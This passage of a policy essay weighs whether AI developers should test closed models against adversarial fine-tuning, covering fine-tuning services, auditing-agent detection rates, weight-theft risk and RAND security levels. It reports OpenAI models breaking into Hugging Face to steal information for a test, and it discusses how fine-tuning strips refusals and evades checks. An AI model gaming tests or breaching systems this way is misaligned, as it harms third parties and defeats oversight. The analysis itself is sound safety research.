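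Anthropic's result changes when the headroom reaches ten points. With five points, the model stays below the threshold, as it does under OpenAI's version 2. With 15 points, the amount fine-tuning adds in this example, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold, as OpenAI would have done in 2023. Headroom can therefore substitute for a fine-tuning test only if it is about as large as the gain from fine-tuning.

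Nobody can know how much fine-tuning improves a model's capabilities without fine-tuning at least some models. The gpt-oss results suggest that the gain also varies by subject, so a company that used the same safety margin for biology and hacking might be too cautious in one field and not cautious enough in the other.

### What outsiders can check

Even a precise promise is of limited use if nobody outside the company can check whether it was kept. In 2023 OpenAI planned to have qualified, independent third parties audit its evaluations by either reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often, and OpenAI's leadership could also request an audit. An auditor with the access needed for either kind of audit could have seen whether the fine-tuned versions existed.

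In version 2, OpenAI said it would work with outside evaluators, where available, if it judged that a deployment needed deeper testing. It also promised to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying a model, with redactions where necessary. It did not specifically promise to publish the amount of fine-tuning, although a full account of the scope would include it.

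Anthropic required staff to write a Capability Report explaining why a model was far enough below a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic would publish key materials with sensitive information removed. Several people could therefore question a weak fine-tuning effort before release, but most of them work for the company or help govern it.

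The general conclusions that companies publish are not much help. In the system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the first under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group had found both models below "High" in all three tracked areas. In version 2 itself, OpenAI stated more broadly that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

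"Without safeguards" could describe a helpful-only model or one that a specialist team has trained for an attack. Readers could expect OpenAI to have tried attack training under the 2023 framework, but under version 2 they should assume it tested just a helpful-only model unless it says otherwise. The same caution applies to the "pre-mitigation" and "low-refusal" results in the early 2025 reports that Bowen and colleagues surveyed.

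### Changes in 2026

Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Its table of contents no longer lists the chapter on capability assessment, which contained the theft assumption. In its place are chapters on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with rules for what the reports contain and how outside reviewers examine them. Version 2.2 therefore shows what Anthropic promised in 2025 and can't be taken as its current commitment.

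In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company says in it that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including where that goes further than the law. The passage on deciding whether a risk is acceptable repeats that one-time elicitation gives only a lower bound. It calls for "appropriate safety margins" but does not mention fine-tuning or say how wide the margins should be. It also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, which makes it more important that those evaluations use strong elicitation.

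In August OpenAI announced a larger revision of its Preparedness Framework. It was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds set there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The announcement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted the same day as the announcement, describes strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

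OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by mid-November 2026, so the fine-tuning clause of version 2 is its latest known position. Its publications since August mostly address a different danger. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing to train it with reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training models without live internet access and using teams of the company's strongest models to try to break out of the containment.

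These measures address the possibility that a model will do harm on its own during training or testing. They do not settle what OpenAI should assume about a criminal who retrains a stolen copy. A safety case could cover that too, since its writers would have to state which attackers they had considered and why their evidence was strong enough. Whether it did would depend largely on whether OpenAI asked them to include theft.

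OpenAI has been selling specialised models, which has brought back some of the testing that Adler wanted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that the company had begun offering a few vetted customers a model specialised in finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. It rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level above its rating for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber.

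Version 2 requires OpenAI to assess every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, including specialised ones. Assessing a specialised model also gives some idea of what a thief might achieve by fine-tuning a stolen general model for the same work. Companies have a commercial reason to build specialised models for cybersecurity, because defenders will pay to find flaws before attackers do. They have much less reason to build and sell a model specialised in making biological weapons, so nobody is likely to test a model fine-tuned for that purpose unless a policy requires it.

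## First ground: customers can fine-tune some closed models

A company that builds a specialised hacking model knows what it has trained the model to do and can choose the buyers. When a company sells fine-tuning, its customers do the specialising with their own data, and the company has to work out what they are up to. This is the most direct reason to test a closed model as if an adversary could retrain it. The argument runs as follows:

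1. The developer or a partner sells customers the means to fine-tune the model.
2. One of those customers may want to do harm.
3. The provider's checks may fail to stop them.
4. The model's danger therefore includes whatever customers can train it to do.

The first premise is a question of fact, and for most of the newest flagship models it appears to be false.

### Which models customers can retrain

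Providers sell fine-tuning in three main forms. Customers can supply worked examples, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They can also supply preferences, pairing each request with a better and a worse answer so that the model learns to favour answers like the better one. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization*, the request is about whether San Francisco is cold today. The better answer gives temperatures, and the worse one just says it isn't particularly cold.

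The third form is reinforcement learning. The customer writes a grader, a rule or program that scores answers, and the platform trains the model to earn higher scores, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains. This form matters most for dangerous skills, because a customer can use it without knowing the solutions. It works better for programming, where a computer can check the result, than for biology, where checking may take weeks in a laboratory.

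OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its published timetable, it stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026. In July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training. The models it offered for fine-tuning were already old. Preference training covered only the GPT-4.1 family and reward training only o4-mini, both released in April 2025. Users in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said that training on worked examples was also limited to GPT-4.1.

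Customers may still be able to fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which sells the service on its own cloud platform. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed reward training as available to customers generally for o4-mini and by invitation only for the newer GPT-5. A partner may also keep selling fine-tuning after the developer stops. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post from February 2026, said the company would let current customers keep training those two older models.

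Google, by contrast, made training on worked examples generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash in November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. By then it was already selling Gemini 4 models. Google also sells reward training, which Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes.

Google's customers have had to wait to fine-tune its newer models. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer who ran a business service on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that Google was about to retire that model and did not yet offer fine-tuning for any Gemini 3 model. The arrival of Gemini 3.8 Flash suggests that customers may later be able to fine-tune a model that they could not fine-tune at release.

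Amazon offers the widest choice of methods. Customers can train Nova 2 Lite on worked examples and adjust all of its weights, according to *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), a notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They can also train it with rewards. Amazon gave customers of its Nova Forge service early access to the more powerful Nova 2 Pro, according to the same notice, but that access may not include permission to retrain the model.

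Nova Forge goes beyond ordinary fine-tuning. eCommerceNews, a trade publication, reports that the service gives customers access to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, and lets them mix in their own data at various stages. Customers run the finished model on Amazon's servers. A checkpoint saved before safety training might already refuse few requests. Adding data that early could also give the model knowledge that its developer had deliberately left out.

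It is less clear whether customers can fine-tune any current Claude model. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic referred to "our own finetuning products", so it had sold fine-tuning in some form or planned to.

| Seller | Most recent model known to be open to fine-tuning | Method | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Worked examples, preferences | Active existing customers, until January 2027 |
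| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Rewards | Invited customers |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Worked examples | Customers generally |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | Worked examples, rewards | Customers generally |

The first premise therefore holds for some older, lighter or restricted models. Customers can prompt a flagship such as GPT-6 Astra but apparently cannot fine-tune it, so the argument does not apply to models like that.

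### Who might misuse the service

The second premise needs little evidence once a service is large. Microsoft had hundreds of customers for fine-tuned GPT-4o models alone, according to its blog, and a provider can't know the intentions of everyone who works for those customers. An invitation-only service has fewer customers, but an employee of an invited company could still misuse it.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the customer has good intentions and the training data is harmless. If this happens when a shop fine-tunes a model to answer questions about deliveries, the danger comes from members of the public who use the shop's chatbot, and vetting the shop would not reveal them.

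### The provider's checks

Providers can intervene before a customer gets access, when the customer submits training data, when training ends, and while the customer uses the fine-tuned model.

Providers vet customers before any training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI offered reward training of o4-mini to verified organisations, and Microsoft's invitations for GPT-5 work similarly. Vetting can exclude customers who won't identify themselves or have no plausible use for the service, but providers can't use it to predict what an approved customer will upload a year later.

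Next, the provider can screen the training data, usually with automatic filters for prohibited content. This works best when the content is plainly harmful. Material about troubleshooting virology experiments is harder to judge, because a vaccine company might upload much the same examples as someone trying to make a weapon. The provider could reject all such material and lose the vaccine company's business, or accept it all and leave the decision to later checks.

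After training, the provider can test the new model before letting the customer use it. OpenAI's guide to preference training lists 13 categories for this test, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts. If the model fails too many examples in any category, OpenAI blocks it and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* also describes safety evaluations, which run even when a customer pauses training and wants to use the unfinished model.

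OpenAI's 13 categories cover what a model is willing to produce, not whether it has become more skilled at virology or hacking. Suppose a customer could fine-tune Larch, the closed model from the earlier example, until it answered 66 virology questions correctly. If it still refused openly dangerous requests, it could pass all 13 categories even though its score had crossed the threshold of 60. To notice the change, the provider would have to rerun its dangerous capability tests on the customer's version. Testing every customer's version would be expensive, but a short version of the tests might be practical for customers who upload biological or security data.

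The last check is monitoring. A fine-tuned closed model still runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can keep monitoring how it is used. This is the main difference between a malicious customer and someone who steals the model. Monitoring also gives the provider a second chance to catch a customer whose training data looked harmless.

Researchers have found that checks of this kind can fail.

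### How well detection works

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried to measure how often better checks would succeed. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, they had an AI auditor decide whether a customer's fine-tuning was harmful. The auditor could read the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, run tests and write small programs. It then scored the fine-tuning's risk from 0 to 10. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor, partly because the stronger Claude Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse some of the work.

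Egler and colleagues assembled eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, all trained through OpenAI's service. They chose harmful cases that ordinary screening of the training data had not caught. With each set of tools, the auditor examined each of the 13 models 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set.

A provider has to choose a score above which it treats a job as harmful. A lower cutoff catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. The table shows the share of audits of harmful jobs in which the auditor flagged the job, at two false-alarm rates.

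| What the auditor could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after training | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All three of these | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The fullest set of tools, with tests adapted to each case | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard set of harmful requests, which resembles a routine safety test run after training, missed about four in five of these cases on its own. Results improved when the auditor could read the data and then design its own test. Even with the fullest set of tools, the auditor missed more than two in five, though the cases may have been harder to detect than a typical malicious customer's attempt.

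The 56.2% figure depends on only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% rate of false alarms means about one mistake. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection with the fullest set of tools fell from about 90 of the 160 harmful audits to about 10. A smaller set of tools did much better under that rule, catching 45.3%. Some false alarms also had a basis, because the auditor had noticed that harmless training had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards.

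Suppose a provider's customers submit 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are harmful. At the 56.2% detection rate, the auditor would flag five or six of the ten. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would also flag about 100 harmless jobs. Staff could reasonably review about 106 jobs by hand, so the detector would be useful, but four or five harmful jobs would go through unreviewed. That might be tolerable if the harm were spam, but much less so if any one of those jobs could help someone make a biological weapon.

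Results may be better in practice. The auditor was a 2025 model, and a newer one might do better. Egler and colleagues left monitoring after deployment for later work, and a provider that added it to auditing might catch some of the customers the auditor missed. But the experiment mainly concerned models that training had made willing to give harmful answers. It did not establish how well an auditor would spot a customer who was making a model more skilled with data that might look like ordinary research.

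The third premise is therefore sound. The provider can make misuse harder and catch a good share of it, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that its checks stop every harmful fine-tuning job.

### Testing the service as customers get it

The three premises don't support the conclusion in its broadest form. If a company sells fine-tuning, the model's danger includes what customers can train it to do through that service, within its rules and checks. To find that out, the company has to have testers use the service as customers. Giving its best engineers a helpful-only model, unlimited data and a large computing budget wouldn't show what customers can do.

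The testers would upload data meant to improve the model at a dangerous task and record which jobs the provider stopped. They would then measure how skilled the models from the remaining jobs were at the task, and try to use them for harmful work with monitoring on. The test has to cover skill as well as refusals, since fine-tuning can change both.

Suppose the data filter always blocks the training that takes Larch to 66, and the best version that gets through scores 55. The company can then argue that its service keeps customers below the threshold of 60. But if the filter lets the stronger training through one time in three, the assessment should include the 66, because a customer might be lucky or might try more than once. The company could lower that risk by suspending any account after the first serious violation, and the testers should check whether it does.

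Providers' limits on training size are a weak safeguard. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* lists a maximum of 20,000 requests for reward training, and in late 2025 Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples for Gemini 2.5 models. Fewer than 100 examples have been enough to undo protections in open-weight models. Microsoft pauses reward training at $5,000, but the customer can resume it with no further cost limit. Such limits may matter more to a customer who wants to teach a difficult skill than to one who only wants fewer refusals.

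The more freedom a fine-tuning service gives customers, the closer a test of that service comes to a worst-case test. A customer who can change all of a model's weights, or add data partway through its original training, has many of the options that someone who stole the model would have. But the provider can still monitor the customer's training and use of the model, which it couldn't do with a thief.

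OpenAI and Anthropic both recognise in their policies that fine-tuning changes what they need to show. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may need a new assessment when it enables fine-tuning, if doing so makes its earlier report on capabilities or safeguards out of date.

Fine-tuning affects the safeguards report more than the capability report. OpenAI bases its capability results on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that report would be out of date if fine-tuning made the model more skilled, but not if it only removed refusals. OpenAI lists three kinds of claim a safeguards report can make about malicious users: that they can't get the model to help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If customers can train away refusals, the first claim weakens and the company has to rely more on the other two.

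Anthropic was blunter in version 2.2 of its policy. It warned that unmoderated fine-tuning for untrusted users might make its misuse tests difficult or impossible to pass, because fine-tuning would probably make safeguards easy to bypass or remove. The warning does not rule out a service that moderates the training or admits only trusted customers, but it gives no reason to expect a company could pass the tests by relying on refusals alone.

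Anthropic also required its staff to document how a model would meet the same standard on a partner's platform, where the safeguards might differ. Such differences would matter for a model such as GPT-4.1, which both OpenAI and Microsoft have let customers fine-tune.

### Testing before the service opens

A developer with no fine-tuning service could object that this testing can wait until it opens one. If it plans to sell only ordinary access, nobody outside the company can retrain the model through an official route, and testers would have to guess at the data limits, filters and customers of a service that doesn't exist. By the time the service opens, the developer will know the rules customers will face and can use any fine-tuning methods researchers have invented in the meantime.

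The usual argument for testing before launch is that the decision to open the service depends on the result. A company that discovers, after announcing fine-tuning and signing up customers, that they can train the model past a threshold will find it awkward to withdraw the offer and may be tempted to explain the result away. The test therefore has to finish while the company can still decide not to offer fine-tuning, or to admit fewer customers, restrict the data or leave out reward training.

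The objection and the reply are compatible. The reply shows that the test must come before the service opens, but not that it must come before the model's first release. If a company launches a model in March and plans to sell fine-tuning in September, it can release the model after an as-deployed test and spend the summer testing the planned service. If it wants to launch both in March, it must finish both tests by then. A company with no such plans can skip the test, provided someone has the authority to stop a product team or a partner from opening a fine-tuning service without it.

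Waiting is reasonable here because the developer decides when fine-tuning starts and, as OpenAI's timetable shows, when it ends. After 6 January 2027, this ground will no longer apply to new training through OpenAI's self-serve platform, although it would still apply to any private arrangement with a chosen customer and to fine-tuning sold by a partner. Existing fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 means 14 January 2027. A provider that discovers a dangerous fine-tuned model can switch it off, but it can't take back the answers the customer has already received.

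## Second ground: the weights may be stolen

A company can close its fine-tuning service at any time, but it has no such control over whether someone steals its weights. A thief could fine-tune the model without data filters or monitoring, limited only by their money and skill. The case for testing against this assumes that someone can steal the weights while the model is still useful for doing harm, that the thief or someone the thief passes them to can fine-tune the model, and that the fine-tuned model lets that person do something they could not already do. It also assumes that the company cannot undo the theft, because otherwise it could wait for one to happen and respond then.

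### What a stolen copy is worth

Many thieves could afford to run a stolen model and train away its refusals, since both cost little compared with training a model from scratch. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, described this danger in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* when he explained why companies tie their security to capability tests.

Making the model better at a dangerous task takes much more money and expertise. In the Larch example, a thief with modest skills could get the 48 correct answers that the helpful-only version gave, but only a well-equipped one could get the 66. The possibility of theft therefore justifies testing a helpful-only version, but it justifies task-specific fine-tuning only if someone with the necessary data and expertise might get the weights.

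The value of a stolen model also depends on what anyone can download for free. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the Chinese developer Moonshot said its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it beat some closed models at particular tasks. Someone who stole a leading closed model would gain whatever it can do beyond the best open-weight model when both are fine-tuned for the task. This advantage shrinks as better open-weight models appear, so a given closed model eventually stops being worth stealing.

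Theft would also let people use a model without the developer monitoring them. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned the accounts it caught misusing its models and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It could do this partly because customers' requests pass through its own systems, whereas a thief would run the model elsewhere.

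Once someone has stolen a copy of the weights, the company can do little about it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that how well legal takedown requests work depends partly on a model's size, because large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. If the company knew who had its weights, it might persuade a cloud provider to cut off a thief who was renting chips. That could delay a criminal group, but it would not delete the copies, and a government could use its own data centres. The company also might not know about the theft. RAND says that most advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that hide inside a network, go undiscovered for years.

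### Five levels of security

In 2024 RAND proposed a scale for how well a company protects its weights, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts in security and AI. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the resources and skill behind them, then described the security a company would need to stop each class. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

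| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
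| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

The same state can mount operations of different classes. According to RAND, leading institutions can carry out more than 100 attacks a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but even the most capable states mount only a handful of the kind that call for SL5. Whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends on how badly a state wants the company's model.

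RAND listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach the weights, including exploiting outdated software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Eight of them are probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states. Strong protection against one method does not make up for weak protection against another, so a company that guards its main copy of the weights very well may still lose them from a forgotten second copy. RAND expected the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes, to make copying easier to notice or prevent. However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression can help thieves smuggle weights out.

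The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Specialists have since begun writing detailed requirements for SL5 in a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

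### How well developers guard their weights

Companies rarely say which security level they have reached. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated informally in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. Her estimate is more than a year old, and security may have improved since.

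Small companies may find the higher levels especially hard to meet. Painter said that some companies had reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. He recalled being told that such a company might have to stop its other work and put the whole team on security.

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 Security Standard to models that reached certain capability thresholds. The standard was meant to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new kinds of attack.

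ASL-3 also excluded what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defined them broadly, including anyone inside the company who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 is otherwise close to SL3, which is meant to stop disgruntled employees. RAND considers reducing the danger from insiders a key goal of that level. A company could therefore meet Anthropic's standard without showing that it could stop the employees best placed to take the weights.

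In July 2026, Anthropic said in version 3.4 of the policy that it would maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic mentions security at around SL4 only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Neither Anthropic's statements nor Thiergart's estimate justifies assuming that a company's weights are safe from a state that wants them.

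### Thefts, copies and break-ins

By 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model's weights and thought a second leak might also qualify. The first was in 2023, when somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online while Meta was sharing them with approved researchers. The possible second was in 2024, when the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders, so nobody had to break into its systems.

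No company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Many reports from those years describe similar-sounding incidents in which no weights were taken.

Weight theft is most often confused with distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. In September, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies had accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The following month, Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move one model's reasoning traces to another, which might make distillation cheaper.

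RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods because it can reproduce some of what makes the weights valuable. But distillation produces a different model, which learns only what the original's answers reveal. If the original refused to discuss dangerous biology, the copy would learn little about it. Fine-tuning the original would therefore be a poor guide to what someone could do with the copy.

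Criminals also steal access to models. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026), Google's security researchers describe groups that break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the victims' expense. One attacker made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. These criminals never had the weights, so they lost access when the victims revoked the stolen keys.

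Some incidents involved information other than model weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face while trying to steal information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). DW reported that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Thiergart mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Research know-how can be even easier to take than documents. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. A rival could use such knowledge to build its own model but would still have to train it.

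The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. A state that copied a model's weights would have little reason to announce it, and the developer might not notice.

### The chance of theft over a model's life

Suppose a company keeps a model's weights for four years, and the chance that someone steals them is 3% in each year. The chance of getting through one year without a theft is then 0.97. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through all four is 0.97 multiplied by itself four times, or about 0.8853. The chance of at least one theft is what remains:

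1 − 0.97^4 = 1 − 0.8853 = 0.1147, or about 11%

The 3% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Assumed chance of theft per year | Over two years | Over four years | Over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 3% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |

Nobody appears to have measured the real rate. The experts who advised RAND scored the feasibility of each method from 1 to 5, but a score describes a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 security. A yearly rate also depends on how many groups try. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, six attempts a year give a yearly chance of theft of about 3%, while 20 attempts give nearly 10%. A company's risk could therefore rise without its defences getting any worse, if its model became more attractive to thieves.

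Each additional copy of the weights also raises the risk of theft. If a partner holds a second copy on its own machines, and that copy has a separate 3% chance of theft each year, the chance of losing at least one of the two over four years is about 22%, the same as for one copy over eight years. The period of risk begins before the model's release, because a thief could take the weights during training or while researchers are still working on them. It ends, for practical purposes, when a model that anyone can download is just as useful for doing harm.

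The 11% is the chance of a theft, which is much higher than the chance of a catastrophe. If only one thief in ten had the means and the wish to fine-tune the model for mass harm, or would pass it to someone who did, the chance of the model reaching such a person would be about 1%. A company could reasonably ignore that risk if the likely harm were a better spam tool, but it should not if the harm were serious help with starting an epidemic.

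Two well-informed people could disagree about the yearly rate of theft by a factor of 100, and no public evidence would settle the matter. It is therefore risky to base the case for or against testing on that rate alone. It is more useful to ask what the likely thieves would gain.

### Do capable thieves need the help?

As a company's security improves, fewer criminals can steal its model weights, which leaves mostly states as potential thieves. But states have the least use for the help that many capability tests measure. A typical biology threshold is whether a model can guide novices through making a known weapon, and a government with its own laboratories can hire people who already know how. The novices who would benefit most from the model could not steal it from a well-guarded company. If this is right, a fine-tuned model's score on a test of novice help is of little use in deciding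 how to guard against theft.

Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it explained why it had excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025. Its threshold for helping people with basic technical training was based on dangerous scenarios in which many users had access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought that a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals across many requests, was more likely than theft to give that many people access. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

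The argument works for a state that steals a model and keeps it to itself, but it is much less convincing if the thief passes the model on.

The trade in stolen access shows how this could happen. According to Help Net Security, Google's researchers found one set of criminals breaking into cloud accounts and another running services that resell the access. Customers of one such service, Jet Night, didn't need to know how to hack; they paid about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models.

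A criminal group with stolen weights could run a similar service on its own chips. It could remove the model's refusals once and then sell access to anyone, including people who couldn't retrain a model themselves. Jet Night had several outages, probably because victims revoked their keys, but a service running stolen weights wouldn't depend on those keys. The police could still find and seize its computers, and running a very large model for many customers would be expensive and hard to hide. Even so, a single theft could give a large number of people access to an unguarded model, which Anthropic expected to happen through a jailbreak.

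A state would be less likely to sell the weights, because a sale would give away its advantage and might expose the theft. But it might share them with an allied government or an armed group it supports, and either might guard them poorly.

Leaks are a simpler way for weights to reach novices. Whoever posted LLaMA's weights online did not need to benefit from the model's dangerous abilities. Once weights are public, everyone who can download and run the model has the same access as the person who leaked them. For testing purposes, a leaked closed model is an open-weight model that its developer never chose to publish and may not have tested for publication.

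The objection does not fit insiders well either, because they can steal weights without a state's hacking skills. RAND put disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates and called insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. Anthropic was probably right that few of its employees could take the weights, but one employee who posts them online can supply everyone. To leave employees with access out of its threat model, a company would need evidence that they are very unlikely to leak the weights, or that a leak would do little harm.

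AI may also widen the group of people who can steal weights. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI models could carry out a sophisticated attack on a company by themselves. If criminals can rent or steal models with similar abilities, a company that was safe from them in 2024 may no longer be safe with the same defences.

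Some capability thresholds describe help that states would want. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic defined such help as making a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists perform roughly like a world-class, state-backed weapons team. A model that crossed this threshold would be most useful to some of the actors best able to steal it. The same is true of models that can find unknown software flaws or speed up weapons research.

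A helpful-only test is also weakest for thresholds like these. A state can supply the specialist data, skilled researchers and computing power that task-specific fine-tuning needs. If the testers use none of these, their score may be far below what the state could achieve. The mismatch between thieves and novices is therefore a good reason to spend less effort on fine-tuning for a novice threshold when a company has strong security and good control over its staff, but not to skip fine-tuning when the threshold concerns a state.

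### Choosing the level of security

A company's estimate of the chance of theft depends on its security, which depends on its test results. The company can therefore reason in a circle, using a low chance of theft to justify a weak test and then using the result to justify security that makes theft more likely. Suppose the company behind Larch assumes nobody will steal the weights, so it tests only a helpful-only version. The model gets 48 questions right, short of the threshold of 60, and the company decides that ordinary security is enough. A thief then gets past that security and fine-tunes Larch until it gets 66.

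Anthropic's reason for excluding the most capable attackers from its ASL-3 standard could have the same problem. It said further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". If a model needed ASL-3, Anthropic would run a follow-up assessment to check that it did not also need ASL-4, the next standard, which was meant to protect against state-level theft.

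This is a reasonable way to decide which attackers to leave out, provided that the follow-up assessment measures what they could do with the weights. Anthropic did not promise that ASL-3 would stop these attackers, so the assessment has to cover the case where they steal the weights. If testers assumed no theft, a low score would show only that these attackers could do little harm as ordinary customers, which could not justify leaving them out of a standard for preventing theft.

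Anthropic said the follow-up assessment would use the same procedures as its main capability assessment, which required testers to treat theft as possible. But those procedures required only basic fine-tuning and assumed a group with moderate resources. A state that can develop a new kind of attack just to reach Anthropic's weights probably has far more. The policy is therefore not outright circular, but testers could follow it fully and still learn little about the attackers it excludes.

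Anthropic could reply that such a state has less to gain because its weapons scientists are already skilled. That may be true of biological weapons in a country with an advanced programme, but Anthropic would need evidence of what the state can already do. A low score from a lightly trained model would not establish it. The reply may be false for cyberattacks, where even an expert team could benefit from a model that works faster than they can and runs continuously.

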